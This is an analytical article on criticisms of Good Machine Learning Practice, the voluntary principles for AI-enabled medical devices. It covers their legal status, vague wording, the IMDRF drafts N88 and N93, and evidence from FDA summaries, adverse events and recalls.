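# Criticisms of Good Machine Learning Practice as voluntary, high-level principles

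## The ten principles and their legal status

Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) is a set of ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning, in which software learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom issued the first version in 2021, and an international forum of regulators adopted a revised version in January 2025. Critics complain that the principles are not binding, contain nothing an outsider could measure, and give no control over a device once it is on sale. Regulators answer that law, guidance and technical standards supply what the principles leave out.

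Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the American test in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Software intended to treat, diagnose, cure, mitigate or prevent disease is a device, but software for hospital administration or for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not. An AI-enabled medical device is one that uses AI, including machine learning, to achieve its medical purpose. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by FDA staff, gives the example of a program that highlights possible nodules on a chest X-ray for the radiologist to check.

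### From a 2019 proposal to an international text

The FDA came to GMLP through the narrower problem of how to regulate AI software that changes after sale. The AI software it had authorised by 2019 was typically "locked", meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Newer software could keep learning after sale and might come to behave differently from the version the agency had reviewed. The 2019 paper proposed letting a manufacturer submit, with its original application, a plan for the changes it expected to make. The manufacturer could later make those changes without a fresh review if it stayed within the plan. In return, the FDA would expect it to follow good practice in building the model, monitor the model in real use and report periodically.

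The FDA barely defined Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) in its paper, which it warned was not even draft guidance. It described GMLP in one sentence as AI best practices "akin to good software engineering practices or quality system practices", gave four examples (relevant data, consistent collection, separation of training data from test data, and clarity towards users), and asked the public what else to include. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) says the FDA provided no further information about these practices. That is a little harsh, but the four examples give an engineer little guidance.

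The FDA then issued an action plan, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices*, promising to encourage a harmonised GMLP by taking more part in standards work. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly issued ten principles, which the MHRA published as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). Petersen and colleagues, writing after that, still found "no detailed practical guideline". They partly excused this, saying that researchers were only beginning to propose solutions to many of the technical problems and that a universal procedure for building a safe and fair model would probably never exist.

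The three agencies then took the text to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. Its management committee had eleven members in January 2024, including the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and Brazil, according to the IMDRF's (2024) terms of reference. Switzerland joined in March 2025, as MedTech Europe's *News from Japan* (2025) reported. The committee works by consensus. The IMDRF's (2025) operating procedures leave the implementation of any guidance to each regulator's discretion and include "not implemented" as one of four recognised statuses. Regulators face some peer pressure to implement, since one that wants to become an affiliate member has to show that it has implemented IMDRF documents or has a detailed plan to. Even so, Zhou and Gattinger (2024), in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*,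 knew of only one major regulator, Health Canada, that had adopted the forum's 2022 document on machine learning terms.

*IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024) described the consultation draft of 1 July 2024 as identical to the 2021 principles. The IMDRF published the final text in January 2025 as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), numbered N88. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) called N88's principles "practically identical" to the 2021 set, with small additions such as attention to whether developers can reproduce the software's results. That description is fair for the headings but less so for some of the wording. N88 also adds a passage on generative AI, where a device maker may build on a large general-purpose model that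 another company controls.

### The ten principles

The IMDRF wrote most of the principles without naming who should act. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate for nearly all of them. In plain terms:

1. The manufacturer understands what the device is for and how it fits into clinical work, and draws on several disciplines throughout the product's life.
2. It follows sound practice in software engineering, device design, security and quality management, and keeps records that let others trace its decisions.
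3. The data for clinical evaluation represent the patients the device will serve, in traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and location, and in adequate numbers.
4. The data that test the model are independent of the data that trained it.
5. The reference standard, which supplies the "right answers" for training and scoring the model, suits the device's purpose, and the manufacturer documents why it chose that standard.
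6. The type and design of model suit the available data and the intended use, and help to limit known risks such as overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not recur in new patients.
7. The manufacturer assesses how people and the device perform together in the intended setting, including the danger that users rely on it too much.
8. Statistically sound tests show how the device performs under clinically relevant conditions.
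9. Users receive clear information about the device's purpose, its performance in relevant subgroups, its data, its limits and its updates, and have a way to raise concerns.
10. The manufacturer can monitor the model in real use, to a degree that fits the risk, and controls the risks of retraining it.

Some of the principles rest on a good deal of practical knowledge. The fourth, for example, calls for training and test data to be independent. If images of the same patient appear in both sets, the test partly measures performance on data the model has already seen, and the measured accuracy is too high. Petrick and colleagues describe a subtler mistake, in which a developer randomly splits images from a single hospital, so both sets share the same scanners and clinical habits. They advise splitting by site, or at least by time. N88 lists patients, sites and data acquisition as sources of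 dependence but does not specify a remedy.

The IMDRF presents N88 as a starting point. Its introduction describes the principles as a "call to action" to standards organisations, regulators and other collaborative bodies, but does not include manufacturers. The FDA's current web page, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, repeats the phrase and adds that the principles "can inform the development of" GMLP. Read literally, this means that others have yet to write GMLP, with the ten principles as their guide. Critics who call the 2021 text "high-level" agree with the regulator's own staff, since Petrick and colleagues use the same word.

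The better complaint is that progress has been slow. In 2021 the three agencies wanted to "lay the foundation". Thirty-nine months later the IMDRF issued nearly the same ten principles and again called on others to build on them. During the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional association, had used its *IMDRF (Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled) WG Comment Form* (2024) to ask the forum to explain how regulators would apply the principles in their decisions, and to write further guidance on quality management, monitoring and retraining. N88 contains no such explanation. A later IMDRF draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), known as N93, builds on N88 and is longer and more technical.

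### Who can enforce what

N88 is voluntary, but it is only one of four kinds of text relevant to a device, and they differ in who can enforce them.

| Kind of text | US example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute and regulation | The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's quality system rule | The FDA, which controls access to the market and inspects manufacturers |
| Guidance | FDA recommendations on planned changes to AI software | Nobody directly, though the FDA can enforce the law that the guidance interprets |
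| Consensus standard | ISO 13485, on quality management | Nobody, until a law or contract makes it compulsory |
| Guiding principles | N88 | Nobody |

The first two rows differ less in practice than on paper. The legal article *From Bench to Bedside* describes FDA guidance as "technically non-binding", while Alqheedan (2026), in *From principles to binding rules*, classes one such document as a de facto regulatory expectation. A firm that departs from guidance still has to satisfy a reviewer some other way, and many will find it easier to follow it. Alqheedan nonetheless sums up the American position as "guidance without a binding floor", which is accurate for the FDA's AI-specific documents but not for medical device regulation generally.

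Even if the maker of the chest X-ray program has never heard of GMLP, it will normally need FDA authorisation before selling the product in the United States. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and puts most medical image-processing software in the middle one. Devices in that class usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, comparing factors such as intended use, design, performance, safety and labelling. If no comparable device exists, a firm with a low- or moderate-risk product can use the De Novo route, which also sets the rules for later devices of that type. High-risk devices go through premarket approval.

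The firm will meet several of the principles during review anyway. Petrick and colleagues treat independent test data as central to performance evaluation, and they write that the FDA generally requires a test of the device with users when a clinician has to interpret the output. This covers much of principles 4 and 7, and it is the best evidence for the regulators' reply. But the FDA exempts some lower-risk devices from premarket review. Outsiders also have trouble checking what the reviewers accepted, because, as *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* points out, only part of a manufacturer's submission is made public.

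The firm must also run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling design, production and complaints. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, which took effect on 2 February 2026, incorporates by reference the international standard for such systems, ISO 13485:2016, making it part of US law. If the standard conflicts with the statute or its regulations, the statute and regulations prevail. The FDA exempts certain device types from most of the rule, but their makers must still keep complaint files.

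The FDA remains responsible for enforcement, and its *Quality Management System Regulation* page explains that a certificate of conformity to ISO 13485 does not exempt a manufacturer from inspection. FDA inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews that they could not see under the old rule. If ISO revises the standard, the new version will bind American manufacturers only after the FDA amends its own regulation.

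A voluntary text acquires legal force when a regulator writes it into a rule. The FDA did this with ISO 13485 and one clause of definitions from a companion standard, ISO 9000, but not with N88. ISO's technical specification on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices, listed as under publication in November 2025, will also bind nobody in the United States unless a law or contract requires it.

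After the sale, the firm has to report serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. This duty predates GMLP and does not depend on it. *From Bench to Bedside* relays strong criticism that these reports capture AI-specific problems poorly.

A manufacturer can therefore ignore GMLP and still have many legal obligations. It is less clear what those obligations mean for a machine learning model in particular. Petersen and colleagues concluded that existing law already requires safety, robustness, transparency and non-discrimination of medical machine learning, "albeit, in many cases, to an uncertain degree". One would expect GMLP to supply the missing detail, and three objections bear on whether it does.

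The simplest criticism is that nobody enforces the principles. Disregarding one does not by itself break American law. How much this matters depends on how far binding rules require the same things, which probably differs from principle to principle. Review already covers the independence of test data, but it is less clear whether it covers, for example, what users learn about performance in subgroups.

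A separate criticism is that the principles contain no measurable criteria, a problem that making N88 compulsory would not fix. N88 calls for samples "of adequate size" and "an appropriate level" of monitoring, but an auditor with complete records could not decide from those words whether a firm had done enough.

The last objection concerns devices already on the market. A model can lose accuracy because patients, inputs or clinical practice change while the software stays the same, a problem known as drift. Principle 10 calls for the ability to monitor deployed models but gives regulators no power to require it, and mandatory reporting of injuries and malfunctions does little good until someone notices one. Much of this criticism concerns the FDA's surveillance of AI devices in general and would apply even if the IMDRF had never written N88.

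## What the documents require and what they leave open

Parts of N88 are easy to check. An auditor could check whether a manufacturer's files contain a reason for the choice of reference standard (principle 5) and whether users have a way to raise concerns (principle 9). For principle 4, the auditor could compare patient identifiers in the training and test data and count the people who appear in both.

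In principle 3 of N88, the IMDRF writes that data collection protocols "aim to ensure" that "relevant" characteristics are "sufficiently" represented in a sample of "adequate size", so that results can be "reasonably" generalised. Two competent auditors deciding how much is enough could disagree about any of those five terms, and N88 contains nothing that would settle their disagreement.

In the heading of principle 4, the IMDRF states without qualification that training datasets are independent of test sets, but in the text below it describes them as "appropriately independent". The qualifier is reasonable because two hospitals may use the same scanners or treat some of the same patients, so complete independence is often unachievable. But the IMDRF does not say how much dependence is acceptable.

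The gap between heading and text is wider in principle 10. In the heading, deployed models "are monitored", but in the sentence below it they have only "the capability for an appropriate level of ongoing monitoring". A firm could build that capability, never use it, and still satisfy the sentence. The 2021 text also referred to capability, but without the words "appropriate level".

The IMDRF's 2024 draft used "should" three times in the principles, and N88 does not use it at all. N88 replaces the draft's recommendations with descriptions, such as that the extent of external validation (testing on data from outside the setting in which the developer built the model) "is proportionate to risk". The result reads like an account of a well-run project, which suits a statement of principles but makes it hard to say what a firm would have to do to breach one.

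### What industry asked the regulators to clarify

Some of the most direct complaints about vagueness came from industry. ISPE went through the 2024 draft phrase by phrase, and its comments show that the draft was not quite identical to the 2021 principles, as Al-Faruque had reported. For instance, ISPE objected to the words "well understood" in principle 1, which are not in the 2021 text. The IMDRF published N88 five months later with most of the disputed wording unchanged.

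| Wording in the 2024 draft | ISPE's objection | N88 |
|---|---|---|
| "well understood" (principle 1) | Unclear whether this means by developers only, or by users and patients too | Unchanged |
| "clinically meaningful needs" (principle 1) | Clinicians and patients may differ on what is meaningful | Unchanged |
| "should ensure" representative data (principle 3) | Not always feasible or necessary | "aim to ensure" |
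| "external validation" (principle 4) | Not a universally understood term | Unchanged |
| "accepted methods" (principle 5) | Could mean accepted by regulators, or by experts more broadly | Unchanged |
| "available data" (principle 6) | Firms do not have equal access to data | Unchanged |
| "human-AI team" (several principles) | No definition | Still in principles 7 and 8, with no definition |
| "software of unknown provenance" (introduction) | No adequate definition | Absent |

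ISPE's proposed changes are less impressive than its criticisms. It proposed deleting "well understood" and "clinically meaningful needs", and replacing "accepted" reference standards with "appropriate" ones, which is no easier to audit. It did not ask for any numerical criteria. It seems to have wanted predictability more than strictness, which would also explain why it asked how regulators would use the principles in their decisions.

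N88 leaves out two of ISPE's requests that would have made the text more concrete. ISPE wanted monitoring plans to define the technology involved, where it runs and whether the monitoring system itself uses AI. It also suggested that a model should signal when an input falls outside the range of its training data.

ISPE also raised a problem with principle 4 that better wording alone would not solve. When a manufacturer only writes prompts for another company's general-purpose model, that company holds the training data and the manufacturer holds the test data. ISPE thought the principle might need a comment on reasonable efforts to keep the two independent. The IMDRF concedes in N88's introduction that such models may bring "unique risks", but principle 4 includes no advice for a manufacturer who cannot see the model's training data.

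The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), the main trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment, had asked the FDA for similar clarifications of the 2021 text. It asked which "relevant characteristics" make study participants representative (principle 3) and which "known risks" developers have to mitigate (principle 6). It also wanted to explore which information belongs in a device's labelling and which in the confidential submission to the regulator (principle 9).

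N88 addresses little of MITA's criticism. The list of example characteristics now includes geographical location and medical condition, but the examples of known risks are the same three as in 2021: overfitting, performance degradation and security risks. Principle 9 lists more information to give users but still doesn't distinguish what belongs in the labelling from what belongs in the submission. MITA also asked the FDA to clarify that judging whether a device suits its intended population is part of regulatory review. If so, the reviewer decides case by case what is adequate, which is a coherent arrangement but not one that N88 describes.

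### The case for flexibility

ISPE wanted the principles to be looser as well as clearer. The draft of principle 3 said that data collection protocols "should ensure" that the data represent the patients, and ISPE proposed "should consider" instead. It argued that a trait such as ethnicity or location may not affect how a particular device performs, and that a rare disease may have too few patients to fill the sample. In such cases, it wanted firms to be able to give a scientific, risk-based justification for the data they used.

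N88's "aim to ensure" falls between the two. The IMDRF gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether ISPE's request prompted it. With this wording, a firm that aimed for representative data but failed to get it has still done what the sentence describes.

The variety of devices is another reason for flexibility, as the IMDRF explains in N93, the draft framework of April 2026. Software that marks possible cancers on an image can be judged by how often its marks are right. In an automated insulin pump, a model predicts blood glucose and another function then decides the dose, so the evaluation may need to look at whether patients do better. A minimum accuracy written for the first device would make little sense for the second. Even two diagnostic programs can differ a great deal, because a missed case matters less if a later test will catch it and more if treatment follows automatically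 from the output.

These are good reasons not to set one number for every device, but much weaker reasons to have no criterion at all, because a regulator can fix the procedure and let each firm choose the number. It could require each firm to write down, before testing, which subgroups matter for its device, the lowest performance it will accept in each, and how precisely it will measure that performance. A firm working on a rare disease could choose a wide margin of error and explain why. An auditor could then check that the plan was written before the test, that it gives reasons for its choices, and that the results met it.

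ISPE's own proposal is close to this, since it wanted firms to justify their choice of data. N88 lets firms choose their data but doesn't clearly call for a justification. Principle 2 calls in general for processes that can record decisions and the reasons for them, but the IMDRF specifies a written rationale only for the reference standard. It could also have specified one for sample size without setting a figure.

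### An illustration: the same score from 50 cases and from 500

An invented example shows what the missing criterion would have to settle. Two devices detect the same disease, and the manufacturer of each reports a sensitivity of 90% in women over 70. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device correctly flags:

sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

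The first manufacturer tested its device on 50 women over 70 who had the disease, and the device found 45 of them. The second tested 500 and found 450. Both results come to 90%, but chance affects the smaller sample more. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured sensitivity and n the number of people with the disease. For the first device the square root comes to 0.042, so the margin is about 8 percentage points and the interval runs from about 82% to 98%. For the second, the root is 0.013, the margin is under 3 points and the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. Ten times as many cases make the interval about three times narrower.

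The data on the first device are compatible with missing as few as 2 or as many as 18 of every 100 sick women. Whether 50 cases are "adequate" depends on how low a sensitivity the test has to rule out. If doctors need a sensitivity of at least 85%, the second device has shown it and the first has not. If 80% is enough, both pass under the approximation used here, which is rough for small samples. Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives the first device an interval of about 79% to 96%, so it narrowly fails the 80% requirement.

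To reach a verdict, an auditor would need a minimum sensitivity, a confidence level and a method of calculation. N88 contains none of these. It calls for "clinically meaningful performance goals" and "statistically sound test plans". A good statistician would take those phrases to mean settling all three in advance, but a less careful firm could decide that the figure of 90% alone satisfies them.

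The example also shows why regulators hesitate to specify a number. If 5% of women over 70 have the disease, a manufacturer that recruits from the general population has to test about 1,000 women in that age group to find 50 cases, and about 10,000 to find 500. For a rare disease, there may not be 500 cases to find.

### How much N93 adds

N93 is the regulators' fullest answer to the requests for detail. The working group sent it to the forum's management committee on 16 January 2026, according to the IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026). The IMDRF (2026) took comments from 11 April to 11 July. Its consultation page shows no responses, with only a note that the working group will collate the feedback and resolve it "where possible". In early September the IMDRF's list of its latest documents still had no final version of N93, so the draft's wording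 could still change.

The N93 draft has 37 pages, compared with nine in N88, and the IMDRF wrote it for manufacturers, whom N88's "call to action" left out. It divides a device's life into eight steps, from planning to withdrawal, and lists technical standards to consider at most of them. It also meets some of the earlier requests. ISPE had asked for a definition of software of unknown provenance and suggested the one in IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, and N93 now quotes it. An appendix responds to MITA's question about labelling with a list of labelling elements, including subgroup performance and the conditions of testing before sale, but does not specify what belongs only in the regulator's file.

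Another appendix links the ten principles to the steps, but only by matching the principles' headings to the framework's own sections. Principle 10, for example, appears beside deployment, monitoring and real-world evaluation, but the table doesn't specify what a firm would have to show at each. The matching is also loose, since Principle 2 covers good engineering "throughout the total product life cycle" but is listed only under planning and model building.

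The appendix on metrics is similarly limited. It briefly explains accuracy, precision, recall (also called sensitivity) and several other metrics, but gives no acceptable level for any of them. It also doesn't warn that some metrics are poorly suited to some devices. For example, if 5% of patients have a disease, a program that flags nobody is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. The IMDRF does tell manufacturers elsewhere in the draft to choose metrics relevant to the intended use, which should exclude such a case.

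The advice on thresholds is more useful. For the planning step, the IMDRF calls it "essential" to specify metrics, acceptance criteria, thresholds and methods of statistical analysis. If the makers of the two imaginary devices had followed this advice, each would have a plan on file with a minimum sensitivity and a method for calculating the interval. An auditor could then compare the result with the plan, which is not possible with N88 alone.

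N93 also handles the rare-disease problem better than N88. Where a firm cannot reasonably represent a group in its data, the IMDRF advises it to document the gap, tell users about it and take measures such as extra local testing or cautious labelling. Synthetic data may help to fill out small groups, but the IMDRF warns in the draft that it may be a poor substitute for human data in validation. The firm keeps its flexibility but still leaves a record that someone else can inspect.

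The manufacturer chooses the level. The maker of the first device could set its minimum at 75%, write that down in advance and pass with 50 cases. N93 lists considerations for judging adequacy: how serious the condition is, whether another step in the clinical workflow can catch errors, and how directly the output leads to treatment. These are sensible, but they do not determine a minimum, and the IMDRF adds only that manufacturers "may benefit from" writing a clear justification. It also considers manufacturers "best positioned to make decisions" about model design.

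Manufacturers helped to write the draft. The IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* working group page lists regulators and participants from nine manufacturers, including Medtronic, Philips and Siemens Healthineers, but no patients' organisation. A group made up this way was unlikely to produce binding minimum requirements, though any regulator would want help with a technical text from manufacturers, who know their devices best.

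The IMDRF describes N93 as neither regulation nor guidance, offers no recommendations for market submissions in any particular country, and leaves each country free to apply "some or all" of the concepts. It therefore declines to answer, at this level, ISPE's question about how regulators would use the principles in their decisions. In *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices*, Eglovitch (2026) nevertheless calls the draft "guidance" throughout. A manufacturer that ignored N93 would break no rule, though manufacturers may well come to treat it as guidance too.

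The wording follows from this status. The IMDRF repeatedly writes that it is "important for manufacturers to consider" something. A firm can show that it considered a matter by producing meeting minutes, whatever it then decided.

### Monitoring after sale

N93 goes well beyond principle 10 on monitoring. The IMDRF distinguishes continuous checks, which are often automated, from structured studies of how a device performs in practice. For the continuous checks, it suggests logging inputs, outputs, model versions and user interactions, with alerts when an important measure crosses a threshold. The studies can reveal problems that don't show up in the logs. For example, if clinicians keep overriding a device whose model appears to be working as expected, the manufacturer may need to look at how the device fits into their work.

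The draft also covers drift, including in generative models, which can give different outputs for the same input. A changed answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has become better or worse. The IMDRF suggests that manufacturers develop measures to distinguish normal variation from real decline, but it does not provide any.

Specifying thresholds is "essential" before sale. After sale, it is only "helpful" to fix in advance the conditions that would prompt an investigation, such as a lasting fall in a safety-critical measure or a widening gap between subgroups. Manufacturers should track subgroups "where feasible". N93 sets no minimum number of cases and no time limit for noticing a decline, although both matter. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 85% in the invented example, a manufacturer that received data on 50 cases a year could not reliably distinguish the fall from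 chance, because the standard error alone is about 4 points.

Getting the data may be harder than choosing the threshold. To measure the sensitivity of a program that marks nodules on chest X-rays, someone has to find out which patients really had nodules, including those the program missed. A hospital may learn this from later scans, but the manufacturer will not know unless the hospital passes it on. The IMDRF's draft N93 places the legal responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer, but acknowledges that the manufacturer may depend on the hospital for much of the data. It advises considering how the two might share responsibilities and communicating this to the user. N93 does not require the hospital to send the data, and it does not say what the manufacturer should do if the hospital declines.

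## What device records and surveys show

The records that would show whether a manufacturer followed the ten principles are mostly confidential. Outsiders can usually read only the short public summary that the FDA publishes about a device it has authorised, so most research on the question counts what several hundred of these summaries contain. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices.

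Law and confidentiality keep much of a submission out of the public summary, so *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* distinguishes between what a manufacturer submits, what FDA reviewers evaluate and what the public can read. If a summary contains no results for women, the manufacturer may never have calculated them, or a reviewer may have studied them closely without their being published. The FDA publishes a detailed account of the evidence on safety and effectiveness after premarket approval, but a 510(k) summary typically covers only the device, its performance tests and the case for substantial equivalence. Nearly all AI-enabled devices took the 510(k) route, so researchers mostly have the less detailed document.

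Studies of summaries are therefore better evidence of what manufacturers disclose than of what they do. Disclosure is still part of GMLP, because principle 9 calls for giving users clear information about a device's performance and limits.

### What the summaries contain

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 for study design, measures of accuracy, safety assessments and comparisons of performance between patient groups. Of these summaries, 46.7% omitted the study design and 53.3% omitted the sample size. Only 4.5% described patients' demographics, and 8.7% contained an assessment of bias. Just 42 summaries (6.1%) mentioned any risk to health, such as a false negative or a user misinterpreting the result.

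Readers cannot work out the margin of error around a reported sensitivity without a sample size. Among summaries that gave one, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. Lin and colleagues also checked the devices' instructions for use and found nothing relevant to their analysis, though better labelling could in principle make up for a poor summary.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a reader could judge how a device would perform in other hospitals and on other patients. It covered 903 devices that the FDA had listed by 31 August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%) and stated that there was none for 218. For the remaining 180, the documents did not indicate whether a study had been done.

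About half of the 505 studies had no stated design. Another 193 were retrospective, meaning they used data collected in the past, and 12 were randomised trials. Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 145 studies (16% of all 903 devices) and on age subgroups for 117 (13%). This is thin public evidence for principle 3, on representative data, and for the part of principle 9 on subgroup performance.

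Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, assessed newer devices with the aims of GMLP explicitly in mind. They examined all 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, more than two years after the principles came out. The summaries for 49 devices (29.2%) gave both sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). Summaries gave patients' sex for 73 devices (43.5%) and race or ethnicity for 26 (15.5%).

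The 29.2% overstates the problem, because three-quarters of the devices belong to radiology, and they include CT scanners and ultrasound machines that use machine learning to produce a better image. Such a scanner does not decide who has a disease, so it has no sensitivity to report in the usual sense. A fairer percentage would count only products that detect or diagnose something. But figures are missing for some of those too. Almarie and colleagues list two clearances of SKOUT, which looks for polyps in the bowel, with neither figure.

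Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a much stricter standard. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered trial. For three of these devices, the trial's main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. They found the trials through links on FDA summary pages, so they would have missed any trial without a link. They counted only 12 devices with a peer-reviewed publication, whereas Lin and colleagues, who searched by device and manufacturer name, had found publications for 272 devices in a much smaller set.

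Even if the count of three is right, it has little to do with GMLP. None of the ten principles calls for a trial of patient outcomes, so a manufacturer could follow them all without running one. The complaint is about how much evidence the FDA requires before it clears a device, and making GMLP binding would not resolve it. Abulibdeh and colleagues also accept that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA has monitoring mechanisms that outsiders cannot see.

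### Reporting before and after 2021

If the principles changed what manufacturers do, summaries should look different after October 2021. Lin and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing 437 devices cleared before 2021 with 254 cleared from 2021 onwards.

| Share of devices with | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment of bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| The timing of data collection (retrospective or prospective) | 39.4% | 52.4% |
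| Test or validation data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed publication | 43.7% | 31.9% |

The rise in bias assessment fits GMLP best, because the principles address representative data and subgroups. The fall in safety assessments is puzzling. Lin and colleagues counted electrical safety and tests of materials that touch the patient as safety assessments, so a shift towards software-only products might explain some of the fall.

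The study's dividing line is also some months too early. A device cleared in the spring of 2021 counts as "after", although the three agencies did not publish the principles until that October. Many devices cleared over the following winter were probably already under review by then, since the median review took 162 days in 2024, according to Almarie and colleagues. The developers would have collected their data earlier still. A firm that changed its data collection because of GMLP might not have had a resulting device cleared by July 2023, when the study's coverage ends.

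In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence under six headings taken from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline on trustworthy AI in healthcare that overlaps with GMLP. The share with evidence on fairness, typically performance by subgroup, rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%, a move away from principle 7, which concerns how people and the device perform together. The odds that a summary covered at least three of the six headings did not change significantly over the period (odds ratio per year 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19).

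The percentages in this study overstate how often the summaries contain relevant evidence. Salih and colleagues retrieved 1,105 summaries, removed 586 that contained no relevant evidence, and calculated their results from the other 519. If the 586 are included, the share with evidence on fairness over the whole period drops from 25.0% to about 12%, and the share with nothing under any heading rises from 24.7% to about 65%. The trends could also change if the proportion removed varied from year to year.

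Reporting on bias and demographics seems to have improved. Almarie and colleagues' figure for race or ethnicity in 2024 is 15.5%, compared with 3.6% in an earlier review they cite, which covered 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. But it would be rash to attribute this to GMLP, because researchers and regulators were paying more attention to bias throughout this period, and an FDA reviewer can ask for subgroup results without mentioning GMLP.

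These studies also don't establish that the remaining gaps exist because the principles are voluntary. None of them compares manufacturers under voluntary principles with manufacturers under binding ones, and many of the devices in the two larger 2025 studies predate GMLP.

Evidence from Europe and Japan suggests that binding law does not by itself produce disclosure. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) found that most of the EU-certified radiology AI tools it examined, all covered by the EU's medical device regulation, had no public information about how the developer collected the training data or which patients the data came from. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found that the package inserts of approved products lacked results by demographic group and details of the testing conditions.

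Manufacturers in both places had to follow binding device law but could still sell products without publishing this information. A duty to publish particular facts would probably do more than a general duty to follow good practice, and *A trustworthy AI reality-check* recommends that the law require this kind of transparency.

### Adverse events and recalls

Public summaries mostly describe a device as it was before sale. To find out what happened afterwards, Lin and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database and its adverse event database, MAUDE, in November 2024. They found 489 adverse event reports about 36 of the 691 devices (5.2%). Of the reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices (5.8%), some more than once. Both rates are lower than those for other devices on the 510(k) route, such as surgical and implantable products.

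AI-enabled devices may be safer, since a program that reads scans is less likely than an implant to injure someone directly. Many have also been on the market only a short time. But Lin and colleagues doubt that the databases are complete. Under-reporting to MAUDE is well documented, and errors by AI are especially easy to miss. If a program for chest X-rays overlooks a nodule and the radiologist does too, the cancer may be found a year later at another hospital, where nobody has reason to connect it with the program.

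Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check on this in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries for each of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of those devices, and 22 of the 43 appeared in neither source.

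This does not prove that users failed to report problems with those 22 devices. A manufacturer can find a fault and recall the product before anyone complains, and Ren and colleagues may have missed some records because they matched them by name. Still, someone who relied on the two sources would have found nothing on half of the recalled devices. Under-reporting plausibly contributes to the low rates, but the data do not show how much.

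Recalls are an imprecise measure of machine learning problems because some have other causes. Lin and colleagues' list includes one device recalled for low battery life, one for a probe handle that might crack, and two for grease that could leave marks on head scans. It also includes software whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis, which is much closer to what GMLP covers. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

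The same problem affects attempts to link recalls to missing evidence. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. They did not adjust for whether the product included hardware. A scanner with one machine-learning feature may have no clinical study of that feature and also have many more parts that can break than standalone software.

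Ren and colleagues did take hardware into account, and their result is weaker. Before adjustment, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The adjusted association they report is for devices whose documents did not make clear whether a study existed. These devices had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with a study, but the 95% credible interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes no difference.

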